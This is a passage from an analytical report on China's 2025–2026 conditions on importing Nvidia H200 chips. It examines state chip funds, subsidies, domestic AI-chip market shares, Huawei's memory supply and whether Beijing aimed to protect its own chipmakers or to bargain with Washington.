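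Defenders of the newer funds can point to several changes. The third phase has a 15-year term, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*, which is long enough for hard technology to mature. Rules issued in January 2025 directed government funds to reduce duplication, banned forced contributions and allowed managers to avoid blame for losses if they had acted in good faith. In January 2026, four ministries added national planning, compulsory registration and annual evaluations, and barred funds from speculation and hidden borrowing.

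DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the new rules improve investment, and note that local governments carried out earlier reforms unevenly. Protecting managers from blame should make them more willing to back difficult projects, but it also gives dishonest managers an excuse when a favoured company fails. The ministries judge funds partly on whether they follow state priorities, which a fund can do while investing in weak companies.

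Critics and defenders also disagree about how much China's industry owes to subsidies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in June 2026 that industrial firms in China had received on average three to eight times more support than firms in its member countries between 2005 and 2024. Semiconductors were among the five most subsidised sectors relative to sales. In reply, Zhu and Guo use data from more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* to argue that companies' own earnings and share sales, rather than cheap credit, increasingly drive growth in the new industries. Their argument is weaker for chips, because the state is a major buyer of shares through the Big Fund.

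Discounts for users avoid some of these problems, because officials do not have to pick the best chipmaker. But a data centre could install domestic chips, leave them idle and claim the discount on electricity used by its Nvidia servers, unless inspectors metered the two sets of chips separately. Cheap power also reduces the pressure on Huawei and others to make their chips more efficient, since the province pays half the cost of the wasted electricity.

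Limits on public budgets may matter more in the end. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since peaking around 2022, as local governments ran short of money. Beijing has relied more on mandates, which make companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on the budget. The H200 conditions fit this pattern, and published totals of government support do not include their cost to companies.

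## Whether the conditions advance chip self-reliance

The purchase conditions cost Chinese companies money and reduce their computing power. For Beijing, that is worthwhile only if the conditions bring China closer to self-reliance, meaning it can meet its need for advanced chips without foreign suppliers that Washington could cut off. Chinese chipmakers have grown, but it is hard to tell how much of that growth the H200 conditions caused.

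### What counts as self-reliance

Market share is an unreliable measure of self-reliance. Suppose Chinese makers and Nvidia each sell a million AI chips in China in a year. If Nvidia's sales then fall by half, the Chinese share rises from 50% to 67%, even though Chinese makers have not produced any more chips.

Self-reliance also differs from technical parity. China could do without Nvidia even if its chips stayed slower, provided it could make and power enough of them. It could also design an excellent chip and still depend on foreign suppliers. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. The 910C counts as Chinese in sales statistics, but foreign governments can stop the supply of its parts.

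Making its own chip-manufacturing equipment would be a further step toward self-reliance for China. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of the country, so SMIC makes Huawei's newest processors without them. If equipment supplies were cut off, the machines SMIC already owns would keep running, at least while it had spare parts. China could therefore meet its need for chips for some years without building all the equipment itself, though it would struggle to add factories.

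The parts Huawei uses show that it is still far from self-reliant. China makes little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, using memory from several sources.

| Huawei chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that a Chinese company could supply |
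| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips would depend on foreign memory. If Huawei's sales grew because it had smuggled in more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its market share would rise, but China would be no more self-reliant.

### The argument for restricting the H200

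The case for the conditions as a route to self-reliance has four premises:

1. Companies that cannot get enough H200s order domestic chips instead.
2. Those orders bring Chinese chipmakers revenue and engineering feedback.
3. The revenue and feedback improve the chips and their software.
4. In the meantime, Chinese AI developers keep enough computing power to compete.

Chinese developers can stay competitive by renting Nvidia chips abroad or buying smuggled ones, but each chip they get this way is one they don't need from Huawei.

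### Market shares

Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chip cards that went to data centres in China in 2025, or 41%, while Nvidia had 55% and AMD 4%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

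| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 2% | 3% |
| Others, including AMD in 2025 | 10% | 19% |

The five Chinese makers in the table had a combined 47% share in the first half of 2026, and Chinese suppliers probably had more than half once smaller makers are included. Li (2026) reached the same conclusion in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. As the headline indicates, Nvidia's lead had lasted longest in training the most advanced models, and Beijing was then about to allow some H200s for that work.

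These shares are based on the number of chips, and the average Chinese chip is slower and cheaper than Nvidia's best. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an estimate that China supplied only 6% of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 20–30% of demand. By that estimate, Chinese makers could have met at most 30% of Chinese demand.

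It is also unclear which chips Nvidia was selling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huang told a podcast in 2026 that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips between January and June. It did not specify which products it had counted or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Hardly any can have been licensed H200s, because very few of those had shipped by mid-July. Some may have been weaker chips that need no licence, and others may have come from distributors' old stock or smugglers. Huang was probably talking about Nvidia's own sales of licensed data centre chips.

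These figures are weak evidence that the H200 conditions advance self-reliance, because most of the increase came before Washington had agreed to sell the H200. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, about half a million in the second half, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The American ban on the H20 in April 2025 and the Chinese guidance against it that August explain the increase better. In early 2026, American licensing would have kept most H200s out of China whatever Beijing had done. Figures for the second half of 2026 will be a fairer test, although Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November will also make them harder to interpret.

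### Where the orders went

Chinese companies placed large orders for domestic chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

Smaller chipmakers gained as well. *The Third Supplier*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance was completing a deal for at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, which would join Huawei and Cambricon as a domestic supplier. IDC's figures imply that Iluvatar shipped about 50,000 cards in 2025, so this order would equal a year's sales.

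According to the newsletter, ByteDance's motive is to protect itself against tighter American controls and the failure of any single Chinese supplier. A company with that motive would buy some domestic chips even without Beijing's conditions. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular order to the conditions, since Washington had already given every large Chinese buyer a reason to find a second source.

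H200 buyers can also switch to another foreign product. The big internet companies' reported order for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards was about twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. Officials who wanted H200 buyers to turn to Huawei would have to restrict the RTX cards too.

### Revenue, feedback and better chips

The Chinese chipmaker Cambricon had record revenue and profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. Over the first nine months, its revenue roughly doubled to 9.5 billion yuan, while its research and development spending grew more slowly, rising 45% to 1.2 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

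Those growth rates imply that Cambricon took in about 4.9 billion yuan more than a year earlier and spent about 380 million of it, or 8%, on additional research. Net profit rose by about 2.1 billion yuan. Higher sales are therefore funding research into better chips, though a government that wanted only the research could fund it more cheaply with a grant.

DeepSeek's experience is better evidence that adoption improves software. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised for Ascend chips and Huawei's CANN software. It had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to optimise for the model. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the release, and Alibaba's and Tencent's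 cloud businesses offered the model within hours, according to Tom's Hardware.

DeepSeek's V4 shows that Huawei's chips can run a leading model well, but not that they could have trained it. Three months later, DeepSeek was among the companies expecting permission to buy H200s for training, so even Huawei's closest partner among model developers still wanted Nvidia's chip.

Epoch AI describes how feedback from developers could help Huawei catch up. Developers who push chips to their limits find where the software wastes time, and the chipmaker fixes the problem and uses what it learns to design the next chip. Nvidia has benefited from this for years. If Huawei's chips reached 40% of their peak speed in training, instead of the 30% assumed in earlier examples, the improvement would be equivalent to having a third more chips.

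However, feedback cannot solve the manufacturing problems. SMIC's leading process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even if Huawei meets its roadmap.

The reported limits on how companies can use H200s also mean that Huawei gets feedback mostly on inference. Companies with approved H200s can keep writing their training code for CUDA, so Huawei learns least about training, which its software handles worst.

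### What happens when chipmakers are sold out

If Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, keeping H200s out doesn't let them sell more chips. Suppose they can make 2 million chips a year and buyers want 2.5 million. On Epoch AI's estimates, one H200 provides as much computing power as about 1.7 of Huawei's chips, so China could let in about 293,000 H200s without leaving any domestic chips unsold. Blocking those H200s would leave domestic output at 2 million, raise prices, and give Chinese companies less computing power.

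The same reasoning supports a volume cap over a ban. Chinese chipmakers lose no sales if officials let in only enough H200s to fill the shortage, but they lose sales of about 180,000 chips if officials let in 400,000. Officials can only guess the size of the shortage, which changes every time a new model becomes popular or a factory improves its output.

Huawei appears to be sold out. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, too few to meet demand, and that their price had risen by about 20%.

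Sources disagree about what limits production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity for Huawei. It estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, when Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic, because many of SMIC's chips have defects and turning a wafer into a finished Ascend processor takes about eight months, compared with three at TSMC. It also notes that Huawei competes for those wafers with makers of smartphone chips and with Cambricon, which plans to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to IDC, Cambricon's total for the first half was about 100,000.

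Memory is probably the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Refusing ByteDance's application for H200s would not increase this year's supply of HBM.

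Cambricon is a less clear case. At the end of September it held inventory worth 11.7 billion yuan, up 41% in a quarter and more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. 凤凰网 interprets this as Cambricon securing supplies for future deliveries. Much of the inventory may be wafers and memory waiting for assembly, but some could be finished chips without a buyer. If so, fewer H200s in China might help Cambricon sell them.

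### Long-term orders and software

Defenders of the conditions can reply that Chinese chipmakers are deciding now how much capacity to have in 2028, and will invest less if they expect Nvidia to take their customers. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If even a tenth of that expansion depended on confidence in domestic demand, the conditions would have a real effect on output, though only after several years.

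There are signs that confidence in future demand matters. CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors in November that long-term supply agreements with major customers had given the company a clearer view of future demand, according to Zhang. *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026) reports that Cambricon has promised its suppliers far more money than before and set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. To meet that target, Cambricon will need about 43 billion yuan in each of 2027 and 2028, more than three times its 2026 total, if its fourth-quarter revenue this year matches its third.

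Neither company's plans appear to depend much on the H200. CXMT's revenue was seven times higher than a year earlier, mainly because of a general memory shortage and its added capacity, so it had good reason to expand regardless of the H200. Cambricon is betting on future demand, and its customers are sharing little of the risk. They had paid it only 141 million yuan in advance by the end of September, less than in June.

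The software reply is stronger because the conditions can improve domestic chips by changing who buys them, even if total output stays the same. Suppose Huawei can sell a million chips either way. If ByteDance can buy all the H200s it wants, Huawei's chips may go to local government data centres, whose engineers won't improve CANN. If ByteDance can't, its engineers have to adapt some of the world's busiest AI services to Huawei's chips, and Huawei learns from the problems they find. eWeek makes a similar point about ByteDance's scale.

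This benefit could outlast the shortage. Once ByteDance has rewritten its inference software for CANN, it can buy more Huawei chips without repeating most of the work, even if Washington later allows the sale of better chips. But a company that expects officials to relax the rules in a few months may rewrite as little as possible, which is one reason the vagueness of the conditions makes them less effective.

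### The cost to AI developers

The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the older H100, which makes it easy to compare with Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's entire 2026 output would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of either chip, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's worldwide output.

| H200s | Number | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered by December 2025 | Over 2 million | More than twice as much |
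| Reported approvals in January | Over 400,000 | 45% |
| Probably delivered to the mainland by November | 20,000 to 100,000 | 2% to 11% |

If Beijing had honoured the January approvals in full and Washington had licensed the chips in time, Chinese companies would have had at least 300,000 more H200s, enough for 30 training clusters of 10,000 chips each. To replace that computing power, Huawei would have to make about 510,000 more chips, raising its output for the year to a third above what is expected. Nobody suggests that the conditions raised production by nearly that much in 2026. They left China with less computing power in the short term, and whether they make up for it depends on how much domestic production they bring forward later.

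Computing power may also be worth less if it arrives late. A company that trains its model six months after its American rivals can lose customers to them, and a better model in 2029 cannot win all those customers back. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, judged in July that the limited imports would let Chinese developers keep training models but still leave them with a real shortfall against American competitors.

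Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the licensing records, thinks H200 sales would help China. In May he said that more Nvidia chips for China would mean fewer for American companies and "a smaller U.S. lead in AI over China", according to TechRepublic. If he is right, Beijing's conditions on buying the chips had some of the same effect as American export controls.

### Training abroad and smuggling

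Chinese companies have two ways to use Nvidia's chips without import approval. They can train models in foreign data centres, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did with Qwen and Doubao. The data centres buy the chips, so China's import rules don't apply. Companies can also buy smuggled chips. By one estimate, smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

Both help Chinese developers keep up but weaken the conditions' effect on domestic demand. Huawei learns nothing from a training run on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Such a run also leaves the developer's code dependent on CUDA and its models on machines that another government can switch off.

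Washington's November rule made foreign data centres harder to use, and in July Trivium China described the black market as squeezed. These limits should increase demand for Chinese chips, but they also make a shortage at home harder on developers. Beijing could more easily be strict about the H200 when ByteDance could train its models elsewhere.

The domestic figures also include Huawei chips that depend on smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 Ascend 950DT chips with smuggled memory would fall to zero if the smuggling stopped, and some of the 910Cs also depend on it.

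### The Chinese debate

Wang and Delach reviewed articles in state newspapers and other commentary close to policymakers, and found arguments for both buying and rejecting the H200. Supporters of buying start from China's shortage of computing power. They argue that Chinese companies have the engineers and the products, but that slow training and limited inference capacity hold them back. Securities Times, a financial newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, reported that heavy training work still favoured the H100 and H200.

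Most authoritative commentary leaned toward the opposite view. In December 2025 the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary relaxation could not restore trust after years of erratic American policy, because companies would still fear the next interruption. Companies had already built systems around the H20 when Washington cut off its supply.

Another objection concerned software. An interview in People's Daily in July 2025 warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and called for China to build its own developer tools. On this view, cheap access to H200s could increase dependence even while supplies were plentiful.

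The White House expected much the same effect. Wang and Delach write that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies reliant on American software. American officials had explained this motive in public, so Chinese commentators did not need to guess at it. If both sides are right about the effect, restricting H200 purchases is a sensible way for China to avoid it.

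The commentary is better evidence of which arguments Beijing finds acceptable than of what Chinese companies think, because an executive who believes domestic chips are inadequate has little reason to write so in a state newspaper. The companies' orders for more than two million H200s are the clearest evidence of their view. The articles also don't show which argument persuaded the officials who set the conditions.

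Officials spoke mostly in general terms. In January 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning presented American chip restrictions as part of a coercive technology policy. This is a reason to avoid dependence on Nvidia, but it doesn't explain why some companies should get 10,000 chips and others none.

### Protection or bargaining

American officials mostly saw the conditions as industrial policy. Four days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips" in favour of its own, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks had backed the sales as a way for American companies to compete with Huawei in its home market. He was relying on news reports, so his remark adds no evidence about Beijing's intentions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later gave the Senate much the same explanation.

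Sacks and McGuire disagree about whether the sales serve American interests, but their claims are compatible, because H200s could both take orders from Huawei and strengthen Chinese AI developers. Beijing's conditions look like an attempt to help the developers without taking orders from Huawei. If Huawei is sold out, though, a moderate number of H200s would take few orders from it, and both Sacks's strategy and Beijing's defence against it would achieve less than either government hoped.

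The rival explanation is that Beijing held back approvals to win concessions from Washington. This is plausible because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, and four months later Trump offered a chip with more than six times its computing speed. After that, Beijing may well have held out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It may also have wanted Washington to relax its controls on HBM, which would help Huawei far more than the H200 conditions do.

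If Beijing set the conditions to protect domestic chipmakers, they should tighten when a large supply of H200s is about to arrive, ease when domestic chips run short, and keep favouring Chinese chips for the work they do well. If Beijing set them to bargain with Washington, its concessions should come around summits or in return for something from Washington.

| Event in 2026 | If the aim was protection | If the aim was bargaining |
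| --- | --- | --- |
| January: customs blocks H200s a day after the new US rule | Expected, as large orders were waiting | Expected, as it creates leverage |
| May: Trump visits Beijing with Huang, but H200 imports do not open | Expected | Surprising, unless the talks on chips failed |
| July: officials allow limited purchases for training | Expected, as domestic chips were short | Surprising without an American concession |
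| August: small deliveries, with most chips to stay off the mainland | Expected | Possible, as Beijing could release the rest later |

The events of January do little to show whether China was protecting its own chipmakers or seeking leverage in negotiations. The customs instruction came just as American licensing became possible, and either motive would explain that timing. The approvals reported two weeks later don't settle the question either, because officials never turned them into deliveries.

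The May summit is more informative. Trump invited Huang to join the trip at a late stage, which fed speculation that the two governments would agree on the H200. Beijing could easily have pleased Trump by approving large imports, but it didn't. It may have asked for something that Washington refused, but no public evidence shows what.

Bargaining does not explain the July decision well. Beijing had objected to Washington's May statement on foreign subsidiaries, yet it eased its own restrictions only about five weeks later. The shortage of domestic chips explains the timing better. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power in the near term. Other analysts quoted in the article described the decision as a compromise that gave Chinese chipmakers time to develop better products.

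Trivium China called the July terms a "just enough" approach. The cap kept Nvidia from crowding out Chinese efforts to make training chips. Trump could claim a success, but in Trivium's view Beijing was conceding little. The firm warned that it would not consider the matter settled until money and chips changed hands, and the small deliveries that followed justified its caution.

The August offshore rule gives some support to the view that the conditions are meant to protect domestic chipmakers, because its reported purpose was to help them. The arrangement could still be useful in negotiations. If Chinese buyers own some of the stock in Hong Kong, Beijing can let those chips in within days as part of a deal, without waiting for Nvidia to make more.

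Protecting domestic chipmakers explains more of the sequence of events than bargaining does, but officials could have had both aims. They may have chosen the limits to protect chipmakers and then noticed that an unpublished limit was also useful in talks. An American offer to sell Blackwell chips or HBM would be a clear test. If Beijing then opened the market to the H200 while Huawei still had unsold chips, bargaining would be the better explanation. If it bought the HBM but kept restricting Nvidia's finished chips, it would be putting its own chipmakers first.
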